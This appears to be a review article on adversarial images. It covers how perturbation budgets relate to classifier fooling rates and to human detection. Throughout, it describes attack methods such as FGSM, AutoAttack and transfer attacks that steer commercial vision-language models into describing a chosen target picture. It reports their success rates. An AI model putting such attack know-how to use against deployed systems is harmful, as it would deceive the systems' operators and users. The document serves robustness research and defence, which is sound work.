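# Perturbation Strength and Visual Quality in Adversarial Images, as People and Machines Judge Them

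## Adversarial images, perturbation size and the meanings of visual quality

An image classifier is a program that labels what a picture shows, choosing from a fixed list of labels such as "panda" or "school bus". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. They contain millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which the builders tune on a large set of labelled pictures. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has changed on purpose so that a classifier mislabels it. People usually still see the right object in the changed picture, and often cannot tell that anything has changed.

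The name goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, classified correctly, and used an optimisation procedure to look for the smallest change that would make the network give a label they had chosen. AlexNet labelled every picture in one set an ostrich after an average distortion of 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. In tests on handwritten digits, some of the altered images also fooled networks trained on different pictures, so the fault did not lie in one badly trained model. Simpler programs had shown the same weakness earlier. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates work on adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004.

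Small changes to an image can also mislead newer models that answer written questions about pictures. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) altered a photograph of a dog on sunlit stone steps so that one such model, Qwen3-VL, described a tabby cat lying there instead. No pixel value changed by more than 1.6% of the full brightness range.

### The size of a perturbation

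To the model, a grey picture is a grid of numbers. An 8-bit file, the usual kind, stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour picture has three such grids, for red, green and blue. Subtract the original grid from the changed one, pixel by pixel, and what remains is the perturbation. Take a grey picture of four pixels, two of which an attacker changes:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}126&200\\64&22\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{changed}}-\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}120&200\\64&30\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{original}}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}+6&0\\0&-8\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{perturbation}}$$

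Three ways of boiling such a grid down to one number are in wide use, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them all:

- **L∞** ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel value, up or down. Here it is 8.
- **L2** is the straight-line distance: square the changes, add them, take the root. Here it is √(6² + 8²) = 10.
- **L0** is the number of changed pixels, here 2. In a colour picture Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours differs.

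Many papers rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1. The L∞ size above then becomes 8/255, or about 0.031, and the L2 size 10/255, or about 0.039, while L0 stays at 2.

Of two changes to a picture, the one that is larger by one of the three sizes can be much smaller by another. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, holds 150,528 values. Moving every value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 12.2, and so does switching 49 pixels from black to white. The first change looks like a faint haze over the whole picture, and the second like a glaring speck. The speck is much larger than the haze by L∞ (1 against 0.031) but much smaller by L0.

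Most attacks in this literature work under an L∞ limit, which lets every pixel value rise or fall by at most a budget, ε (epsilon), and lets any number of values change. At 1/255, as Zhang and colleagues explain, each value can only drop by one step, stay the same or rise by one step. They tested budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, which cover the usual range and run from 0.4% to 6.3% of full brightness. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) describes 8/255 as the typical single value in robustness tests. When the attacker cannot inspect the target model, 16/255 is common, according to a large review, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026).

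A perturbation budget limits only the size of a change. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, explicitly warns that an L∞ bound alone does not show how distorted an image is, and it declines to call its own perturbations imperceptible. Large changes can also be hard to notice. Most people will hardly notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, yet for most images this is a large change in L∞, L2 and L0, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

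### The one-step attack

The simplest recipe for spending a budget is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. During training, a cost function J measures how wrong the network's answer is, and the training program works out how J would respond to a small change in each weight. The attacker turns the same calculation on the pixels. The weights stay fixed, and the gradient of J shows, for each pixel value, whether brightening or darkening it would make the answer worse. The attack throws away everything in the gradient except the direction, and moves every value by the full ε that way:

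$$x' = x + \varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

In the formula, x is the original image, x′ is the adversarial one, y is the correct label and θ is the weights. The sign function returns +1 or −1, or 0 where the gradient is zero. The attack takes one pass, and later methods repeat it in smaller steps.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes matter using a simple model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are n values and the weights have average magnitude m. Raising each value by ε where its weight is positive, and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative, shifts the total by ε·m·n. The shift therefore grows with the size of the picture, even though the cap on each pixel's change stays the same. If m is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, changing one value shifts the total by about 0.00004, but changing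 all 150,528 values of a colour picture shifts it by almost 6. They argue that real networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

In their best-known demonstration, the network GoogLeNet correctly identifies an image of a panda, then labels it a gibbon after a perturbation of ε = 0.007. On GoogLeNet's own number scale, that is about one step of an 8-bit file. Perturbation budgets can't be compared directly across different scales and datasets. For example, the same paper's tests on handwritten digits use ε = 0.25, or 64/255, which would be enormous for a photograph. They defend this choice by noting that each pixel in those pictures is roughly "ink" or "no ink", and that people read the results without difficulty.

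### What the attacker knows, and how to count success

Computing the gradient in the formula requires the model's weights. A white-box attack uses full access to the model it is meant to fool. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks that access, so they compute the adversarial image on a different model, the surrogate, and hope it fools the target too. Success rates often differ greatly between the two kinds of attack. Wang and colleagues ran the one-step attack at 16/255 on ResNet-50, a standard network. The images fooled ResNet-50 49.2% of the time and ViT, a network with a quite different design, 11.9% of the time. They fooled VGG-16, an older, related network, 54.6% of the time, slightly more often than the surrogate.

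These percentages are fooling rates, also called attack success rates, meaning the share of the images a model first read correctly that it misreads after the change. Some published figures use other definitions. Suppose a model reads 800 of 1,000 pictures correctly, an attack makes it misread 600 of those, and 100 of the 200 pictures it already had wrong move to another wrong label. The fooling rate is 600 out of 800, or 75%. Counting all wrong answers after the attack gives 80%. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) defines its "fooling ratio" as the share of all pictures whose label changes, which here is 70%. Papers on defences tend to report the accuracy that remains after the attack, here 20%.

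The criterion for success matters even more when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found that, at 2/255, Qwen3-VL confirmed the presence of the attacker's chosen object in 35.0% of the image pairs they tested. The success rate fell to 8.7% when the model also had to name that object as the main one and deny that the original object was there.

Fooling rates also depend on how the target model was trained. In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial images throughout training and give them to the model with the correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and adversarial digits equal weight in the training loss, and the network's error on one-step attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The method lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, at least on tasks harder than recognizing digits. In Redgrave and Czajka's tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small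 photographs in ten classes, a standard version of the method lowered a ResNet-18 network's accuracy on unaltered images from 91.7% to 74.4%, but raised its accuracy under attack at 8/255 from zero to 28.4%.

### Four meanings of visual quality

In describing human judgments, authors use "visual quality" and related terms such as "imperceptible" to mean at least four different things. These meanings differ in what the viewer sees and in the question the viewer answers.

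| Meaning | What viewers see | What they judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The changed image beside its original | How different the two look |
| Detectability of tampering | Usually the changed image alone | Whether someone has altered it |
| Naturalness | The changed image alone | Whether it looks like an ordinary picture |
| Label preservation | The changed image alone | What object it shows |

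In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) measured the fidelity of adversarial images. They insisted on that word because how closely an image matches a reference is separate from how much people like it. Their 18 viewers saw the original on the left and the adversarial image on the right, and graded the damage from 5 (imperceptible) to 1 (very annoying). The average grade is the mean opinion score, which formulas such as PSNR and SSIM are meant to predict without viewers.

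Redgrave and Czajka measured detectability by showing 330 people one picture at a time and asking whether it had been perturbed. The detection rate is the share of perturbed pictures that people correctly identify. A viewer who called every picture perturbed would score 100%, so such a study also needs unperturbed pictures, and theirs included them. Gilmer and colleagues add that any such result depends on how long people may look and how much they care about finding a difference.

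A picture can pass any one of the four tests and fail another. A clumsy photomontage of a cat on the moon, perturbed by 1/255, looks the same as its original, so its fidelity is excellent, but nobody would take it for a natural picture. If a red car is carefully recoloured blue, people who see only the result have no reason to suspect tampering, but anyone who sees it next to the original notices the difference at once. Several attacks shift colours like this, with no cap on pixel values, though *Demiguise Attack* (2021) describes the images from two well-known ones as unrealistic and easy for people to notice.

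An adversarial image can look natural without preserving its label, though this is unusual. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into an ordinary, slightly shaky 5 by changing 20 pixels. A model that has learned to ignore small changes still classifies it as a 3, which is now wrong because people see a 5. Heavy noise can do the reverse, preserving the label while being easy to detect. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, chose a perturbation budget of 32/255 so that viewers would notice the perturbation on the screen but, given unlimited time, would still name the same animal.

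Which test matters depends on who will look at the picture and why. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The audience wants the pirate to succeed and will accept cropping or an added border if the fight remains watchable. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could not find one convincing real attack that required the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original. Redgrave and Czajka, who consider a human operator working alongside the model, put more weight on invisibility. The operator has a chance to catch the error and explain it if the perturbation is visible, but not if it is invisible. Both positions seem right for their own cases, and they require different measurements.

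### Two curves over one budget

*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software library of attacks, describes the usual trade-off, in which a larger ε makes a wrong answer more likely but also makes the perturbation easier for a human to detect. Each effect can be plotted as a curve with the budget on the horizontal axis. One curve shows the fooling rate of a given model under a given attack. The other shows how people respond to the same images, as a detection rate or as one of the other three measures.

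Published work mostly reports only the first curve, which *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) criticises as incomplete. Redgrave and Czajka report both curves for photographs of birds. At a perturbation strength of 1/255, which people rarely noticed, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 without adversarial training fell from 73.7% to 0.15%, a fooling rate above 99%. Viewers detected most of the altered images only at 4/255 and above. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its correct answers at 1/255, so an attacker needs a stronger perturbation to fool it as often, and people are more likely to notice the change.

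The question is whether there is a range of perturbation budgets where the machine curve is already high and the human curve is still low, how wide that range is, and how far it shifts with the model, the attack and the meaning of visual quality used for the human curve.

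## How fooling rates rise with perturbation strength

Random noise of one brightness step usually leaves a classifier's answer unchanged. An attacker who changes the same pixel values by the same amount can overturn almost every correct answer of a model without adversarial training. The two perturbations have the same L∞ and L2 sizes, so the difference in their effect comes from which values go up and which go down.

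### Aimed changes against random ones

The linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain the one-step attack also shows how large this gap can be. Write w for the list of weights and wᵢ for a single one. An aimed perturbation follows the sign of every weight, so each pixel value adds its full ε|wᵢ| to the score, and no perturbation within the budget can do more. If a coin toss decides each direction instead, the contributions mostly cancel. They average out to zero, and the typical size of what remains (its standard deviation) depends on the L2 length of w:

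$$\text{aimed shift}=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\qquad\qquad\text{typical random shift}=\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The earlier example had 150,528 values, a budget of 1/255, and weights that all had magnitude 0.01. An aimed perturbation shifts the score by about 5.9, while coin-toss noise of the same strength typically shifts it by about 0.015. The ratio is about 388, the square root of 150,528. Coin-toss noise would typically have to move every pixel value by 388 steps to shift the score by 5.9, but the whole range from black to white has only 255 steps.

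This ratio is largest when all the weights are equal. If nine weights in ten were zero, it would drop to about 123. The ratio is also lower for small pictures. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, which limits the ratio to 55.

The same model explains why the fooling rate rises with the budget. Suppose the label depends on whether the score is above or below zero. With the weights above, an attacker can flip the label of a picture that scores +3 at a budget of about 0.5/255, but needs about 2/255 for one that scores +12. Each picture therefore has its own threshold, and the fooling rate at a given budget is the share of correctly classified pictures whose thresholds lie below it. Deep networks have no such simple formula for the threshold, but each picture still has one. Any perturbation that fits within 2/255 also fits within 4/255, so the fooling rate of a perfect white-box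 attack can never fall as the budget grows, although the thresholds differ between models.

### How far the linear argument reaches

The one-step attack is optimal for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argue that the same reasoning extends to deep networks because engineers deliberately build these from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. The gradient should then remain a fair guide for some distance around each picture.

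One of their control experiments directly compares aimed and random changes. They trained digit classifiers on pictures with random noise added, to see whether this would make the networks resist the one-step attack. The attack caused an error rate of 89.4% without this training, 86.2% when the noise for each pixel was picked at random from two values, and 90.4% when it was drawn evenly from the allowed range. The linear model predicts this failure because random noise barely changes the score, so a network learns little from training on it.

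Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between attacks and random noise in models that answer questions about pictures. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, they attacked a model's confidence while leaving its answers unchanged. They scored how well the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For one confidence measure on the model Gemma-3-12B, the attack at 8/255 lowered the score by 0.43, while random noise of the same size lowered it by 0.02.

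The linear argument is much less useful for predicting how many classifications a given perturbation budget will change. An attacker gains nothing by taking more than one step against a linear model, but in a deep network the gradient changes along the way, and an attacker who recomputes it does far better. The one-step attack at 16/255 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 about half the time in the review by Wang and colleagues. Stronger attacks fooled a ResNet-50 on more than 99% of bird photographs at 1/255 in the tests by Redgrave and Czajka. The networks had learned different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but a sixteenfold difference in budget leaves little doubt that the one-step attack uses most of its budget ineffectively.

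### Undefended models fail at the first step or two

Redgrave and Czajka ran their tests with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three use the model's gradients, and the fourth only queries the model, as a check on defences that merely make the gradients useless. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each network still labelled correctly, averaged over five training runs. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 classes. WideResNet is a wider version of ResNet.

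| Network and pictures | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Undefended** | | | | | |
| ResNet-50, birds | 73.7 | 0.15 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.7 | 14.1 | 1.7 | 0.05 | 0.0 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 37.5 | 5.6 | 0.03 | 0.0 |
| **Adversarially trained** | | | | | |
| ResNet-50, birds | 34.6 | 27.8 | 22.2 | 13.4 | 4.6 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 57.4 | 50.7 | 44.2 | 33.2 | 17.2 |
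| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 83.9 | 80.1 | 76.0 | 66.3 | 45.5 |

Raising the perturbation strength from 1/255 to 8/255 does at most 0.15 points of extra damage to the undefended bird classifier, and it makes the perturbation far easier for people to spot. On CIFAR-10, going from 1/255 to 2/255 raises the fooling rate from 60% to 94%, but going beyond 2/255 adds very little.

The bird photographs measure 224 by 224 pixels and the CIFAR pictures 32 by 32, so by the linear argument the fooling rate should rise faster for the birds. But picture size can't be the whole explanation, because the two CIFAR sets have pictures of the same size, and at 1/255 the fooling rate is 60% with ten classes and 81% with a hundred. Telling 200 species of bird apart is also a fine-grained task, and a picture that lies close to several similar classes probably needs a smaller perturbation to be misclassified. These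 tests don't separate the effect of the classes from that of picture size.

An 8-bit file cannot record a change smaller than one step (1/255) in a pixel value, so an attacker who wants a smaller perturbation has to change fewer pixel values. Khanmohammadi and colleagues saved their attacked pictures as 8-bit files, and in about 7,000 of 120,000 cases rounding erased the whole perturbation.

They also tested four vision-language models at perturbation budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, checking whether the attack pushed each model's internal state along a direction they had separately linked to correct and wrong answers. It did at every budget, for all four models and all three sets of questions. The effect at 2/255 fits the pattern of early failure. But they recorded only whether the push occurred, and the attack is designed to leave the answers unchanged, so the results give no fooling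 rates to compare with Redgrave and Czajka's curves.

### Defended models turn strength into a real choice

Goodfellow and colleagues worked out that adversarial training of a linear classifier on worst-case perturbations amounts to subtracting ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes from the score in favour of the correct label. The classifier can compensate only by finding weights that separate the classes well while keeping that sum small. The same sum determines how far an attacker can shift the score for a given ε. Deep networks can, in principle, also keep their output nearly constant around each training picture while still giving different pictures different labels, which a linear model cannot do.

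In Redgrave and Czajka's tests, the thresholds of the defended networks are spread over the whole range of budgets. For the adversarially trained WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the accuracies in the table correspond to fooling rates of 4.5%, 9.4%, 20.9% and 45.7%. Each doubling of the budget roughly doubles the fooling rate, so each extra brightness step fools the network on about five more pictures in a hundred. Fooling this network half the time takes slightly more than 8/255. The same rate takes about 3/255 for the defended bird classifier, by interpolation between the tested budgets, and less than 1/255 for the undefended networks in the table.

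Which of two defences works better can depend on the perturbation budget. Redgrave and Czajka propose a variant of adversarial training that leaves the most important parts of each picture unperturbed. With automatically chosen regions, their ResNet-50 labels 44.0% of the birds correctly at 1/255, against 27.8% for the standard method. The two are almost level at 4/255, and at 8/255 the new method is behind, at 1.6% against 4.6%. At 1/255 the new method also has the higher fooling rate, 23% against 20%, even though it labels many more attacked birds correctly. It has more correct answers to lose, since it labels 57.2% of unaltered birds correctly and the standard network only 34.6%, a difference that the fooling rate does not measure.

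Published figures for the best current defences mostly cover one perturbation budget per dataset. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 on ImageNet, which contains everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results of all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for four strong ImageNet models, each tested on the same 1,000 pictures. The fooling rates below are calculated from the models' accuracy on clean and attacked pictures.

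| Defended model | Pictures and budget | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 20% |
| Average of 98 models | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 39% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 60.1% | 24% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 33% |
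| ResNet-101 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 41% |
| Average of 30 models | ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 36% |

The best defended network on CIFAR-10 keeps four in five of its correct answers at a perturbation budget where an undefended network keeps none. An attacker who stays at 1/255 or 2/255 will probably fail on most pictures against such a network, and the stronger perturbations needed to succeed more often are easier to see.

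These figures depend on the quality of the attack as well as the perturbation limit. Reznik and colleagues also report results for a plain 100-step gradient attack at the same 4/255. ResNet-101's accuracy is 46.5% under this attack and 42.2% under AutoAttack. For Swin-L, the difference is only 1.6 points. Since no attack is perfect, every measured fooling rate is a lower limit on what is possible at a given perturbation limit.

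Adversarial training still reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures, which is one reason not to treat undefended models as obsolete. Bunzel compared each defended ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same or closest design and found an average loss of 8.5 percentage points. He argues that a gap of ten points may make a model unusable in a product. An operator who sees no immediate threat therefore has a good reason to deploy the undefended version, which a white-box attacker can fool with almost no sacrifice in visual quality.

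### Transfer attacks need a larger budget

The linear example can be stretched to show how much aim a transfer attack loses. Suppose the surrogate and the target have weights of the same magnitude, and the signs agree for a fraction p of the pixel values. Wherever they disagree, the perturbation pushes the target's score the wrong way, so the shift shrinks from ε·m·n to

$$\varepsilon\, m\, n\,(2p-1),$$

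where m is the magnitude of the weights and n the number of pixel values. If the signs agree for 55% of the values, a tenth of the shift survives. The attacker then needs 10/255 to do what 1/255 does with full access. Real networks are not linear, but the toy model gives the right general idea: imperfect aim can be made up for with strength.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent measurements by perturbation budget. Its attack adjusts a photograph until three openly available image encoders, programs that turn a picture into a list of numbers, give it numbers close to those of an unrelated target picture. A commercial model then describes the altered photograph and the target. Another model rates how similar the two descriptions are from 0 to 1, and anything above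 0.5 counts as a success.

On 100 pairs of pictures, they averaged the success rate over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini-3-flash, three commercial models that newer versions have since replaced:

| Budget | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 4.0% | 28.3% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

This curve starts to rise at perturbation strengths where the curve for undefended models under white-box attack has already flattened out. Part of the difference comes from the goal, since making a model describe one particular wrong picture is harder than making it give any wrong label. The table therefore can't isolate the effect of transfer, but it does show that the fooling rate rises substantially with every doubling of the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 32/255.

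The height of the curve also depends on the scoring rule. In a larger test at 16/255, with 1,000 pairs, the average success rate over the same three models is 57% when success requires a similarity above 0.5. The rate is 85% with a threshold of 0.3, 39% with 0.7, and 7% with 0.9. The gain from lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 is larger than the gain from doubling the budget to 32/255 in the smaller test. Comparing two published curves therefore requires checking the threshold as carefully as the budget.

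A better attack method can substitute for a stronger perturbation to a considerable extent. At the same 16/255, an earlier method, M-Attack, averages 33% on these three models, and a still older one, AttackVLM, failed on all 100 pairs that Yuan and colleagues tested. The choice of surrogate also matters, since their own attack averages only 14% with one encoder instead of three. A perturbation that has to work on several encoders at once is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them.

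*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tests two attacks on a model that matches pictures with captions, using a different model of that kind to create the attacks. When the image budget rises from 8/255 to 16/255, the success rate of the older attack, DRA, rises from 44.8% to 57.1%, and that of the newer one, SimVLA, from 63.3% to 72.2%. The newer attack therefore succeeds more often at 8/255 than the older one does at twice that strength. As attack design improves, the budget an attacker needs against a given target is likely to shrink.

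Some models are much easier to fool than others. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested budgets of 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255 and found that success against LLaVA, an open vision-language model, rose at every step for every method. Its own method reached 66% at 16/255, while most of the others levelled off at 40–50%. Against the commercial models GPT-4o and Gemini, the same method reached at most 20% at that budget. Some attacks hardly transfer between models. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues computed their confidence attack on one model at 8/255 and tested the images on another, the second model's confidence fell by at most 0.05 on their scale, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 for the first.

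Occasionally, a stronger perturbation does not raise the fooling rate. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that targeted success generally rises with the perturbation budget, but stays at around 2% for one model, Phi-3.5-Vision. The model may be highly robust, as the paper says, but a flat curve near zero can also mean that the attack isn't working properly. Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran into this problem when their copy of one model's image-preparation step did not quite match the original, so the attack followed slightly wrong gradients. In one test, the model scored 0.74 under attack and 0.75 without it, although nothing had made the model more resistant. One would want to see other kinds of attack fail too before concluding from a flat curve that a model is robust.

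When transfer attacks succeed, they mostly do so with perturbations that are hard to call invisible. Yuan and colleagues use a budget of 16/255 by default, twice the usual budget in robustness tests, and describe 32/255 as far above what the field usually treats as imperceptible.

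## At what strength people notice a perturbation

Findings vary widely on how strong a perturbation has to be before people notice it. In one survey, viewers noticed more than 80% of photographs perturbed at 8/255. In another, viewers noticed 27.4% at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. A panel of specialists who inspected printed ballots accepted 16/255 as imperceptible. The studies used different attacks, pictures and questions, and their viewers differed in how readily they called a picture altered.

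### Birds, everyday photographs and ballots

Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people through Prolific, an online survey platform. Participants first saw an unperturbed picture and one perturbed at 8/255, then a second pair with a perturbation of only 1/255, to warn them that the task could be hard. They then judged whether each of 50 images was perturbed. The images were ten bird photographs, each 224 pixels square, in five versions, one unperturbed and the others perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. This gave 16,500 judgements, or 3,300 for each version.

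People almost always missed the perturbation at 1/255 and still did poorly at 2/255. They noticed it in most of the pictures at 4/255 and in more than 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations of 8/255, the usual strength in robustness tests, may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful attacks. They chart how often people flagged the unperturbed pictures but don't give the number, which makes the other percentages harder to interpret.

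Detection was much lower for M-Attack-V2, a transfer attack on commercial vision-language models from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its predecessor, M-Attack, also uses image encoders to pull a photograph towards a target picture, matching random crops of one to random crops of the other. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients from successive crops were almost unrelated, even when the crops overlapped heavily, so M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of ten crops at each step. If each crop's gradient is a shared direction μ plus an error specific to that crop, and the errors are unrelated, averaging K crops preserves μ and divides the variance of the error by K.

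They measured success on 100 pairs of pictures, again using another model as judge. They counted any score above 0.3 as a success, whereas Yuan and colleagues required more than 0.5. In the human test, ten groups of viewers labelled 50 pictures as "perturbed" or "clean", and half of the pictures were perturbed.

| | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack success** | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
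| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |
| **Human viewers** | | | |
| Perturbed pictures flagged | not tested | 27.4% | 42% |
| Clean pictures flagged | not tested | 6.9% | 2% |

Doubling the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raises the attack's success rate against the three GPT-6 models by 9 to 24 points and human detection by about 15 points. It barely raises the success rate against Grok 4.7. The success rates are rough, since the rate for GPT-6 Luna at 16/255 was 58% in this comparison but 76% in the paper's main one.

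An attacker who alters ballots does need to avoid suspicion. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) consider someone who has compromised a ballot printer and adds noise to blank bubbles so that a machine-learning classifier reads them as filled. Six US election-security experts looked at printed examples and chose an imperceptible level for each type of attack by majority vote. For L∞ attacks they chose 16/255, from a range of 4/255 to 255/255. The form of the change also mattered, as they accepted only one changed pixel per bubble when that pixel could take any value, but 20 when each could change by at most 64/255.

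The 16/255 level comes from a vote among the experts, and Kamal and colleagues do not report how often the experts could tell perturbed bubbles from clean ones. It is therefore a judgement about what the experts would accept, and can't be compared directly with a detection rate.

### Why a detection rate needs a false-alarm rate

A viewer who calls a picture altered may have seen the perturbation or may just be quick to suspect one. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of unaltered pictures that viewers also flag, helps to tell these apart. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) showed video clips to ten people, who flagged 32.4% of the clips containing one type of attack and 34.2% of the clips with no attack, so they showed no ability to spot that attack. The viewers in the study by Zhao and colleagues flagged only 27.4% of the pictures at 8/255, but they flagged four times as many perturbed pictures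 as clean ones. Judged by detection rates alone, the video attack would wrongly seem easier to see.

The results at 1/255 rule out the same problem in the bird survey. Four out of five of its pictures were perturbed, and a viewer who saw no difference but guessed "perturbed" four times in five would flag 80% of the pictures at 8/255 and also 80% of those at 1/255. Real viewers almost always missed the perturbation at 1/255. People are unlikely to flag clean pictures more often than pictures that differ from them by a single brightness step, so the false-alarm rate was probably low as well.

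### Measuring sensitivity with d′

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"). The theory assumes that each picture gives the viewer some impression of having been altered. For clean pictures, the strength of this impression follows a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. For perturbed pictures, the curve has the same width but is centred on d′. The viewer sets a threshold and answers "altered" whenever the strength of the impression exceeds it.

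A cautious viewer sets the threshold high, and so raises few false alarms but misses many perturbed pictures. A suspicious viewer sets it low and gets more of both detections and false alarms. The distance between the two curves is the same in both cases, and it follows from the two rates:

$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the viewer cannot tell perturbed pictures from clean ones. A viewer who favours neither answer and sees equal numbers of perturbed and clean pictures is right 69% of the time when d′ is 1 and 84% of the time when it is 2.

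Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, report both of the rates that the formula needs. They took 50 clean pictures and 50 from each of four transfer attacks, and showed them one at a time to eight people, who said whether each was original or modified. The viewers called clean pictures original in 91.5% of trials, so the false-alarm rate was 8.5%. They called images from P2FA, an attack that changes pixel values directly, original in only 11.5% of trials, which makes the detection rate 88.5%:

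$$d' = z(0.885) - z(0.085) = 1.20 + 1.37 \approx 2.6$$

DiffAttack builds its images with a diffusion model, the kind of program behind many image generators. Viewers called its images original in 57% of trials, so they detected 43%:

$$d' = z(0.43) - z(0.085) = -0.18 + 1.37 \approx 1.2$$

Viewers could tell DiffAttack's images from originals better than chance would predict. They called DiffAttack's images "original" 57% of the time, near the 50% that Shaar and colleagues give as the chance level for their question, but they called real originals "original" far more often. With a d′ of 1.2, a viewer with no bias toward either answer would be right about 73% of the time.

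The same calculation works for the other two attacks that Shaar and colleagues tested and for M-Attack-V2:

| Perturbed images | Perturbed images flagged | Clean images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 88.5% | 8.5% | 2.57 |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 81.0% | 8.5% | 2.25 |
| GI-FGSM | 80.8% | 8.5% | 2.24 |
| DiffAttack | 43.0% | 8.5% | 1.20 |
| M-Attack-V2, 16/255 | 42.0% | 2.0% | 1.85 |
| M-Attack-V2, 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 |

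DiffAttack and M-Attack-V2 at 16/255 have almost the same detection rate, but viewers distinguished M-Attack-V2's images from clean ones more reliably because they rarely mistook clean images for altered ones.

These values are approximate. Shaar and colleagues treat their study as a rough indication because it had only eight viewers, and calculating d′ from pooled answers ignores differences between people. When the false-alarm rate is very low, small changes in it also shift d′ considerably. If viewers had flagged 4% instead of 2% of the clean pictures in the 16/255 test of M-Attack-V2, d′ would have been 1.5 instead of 1.9.

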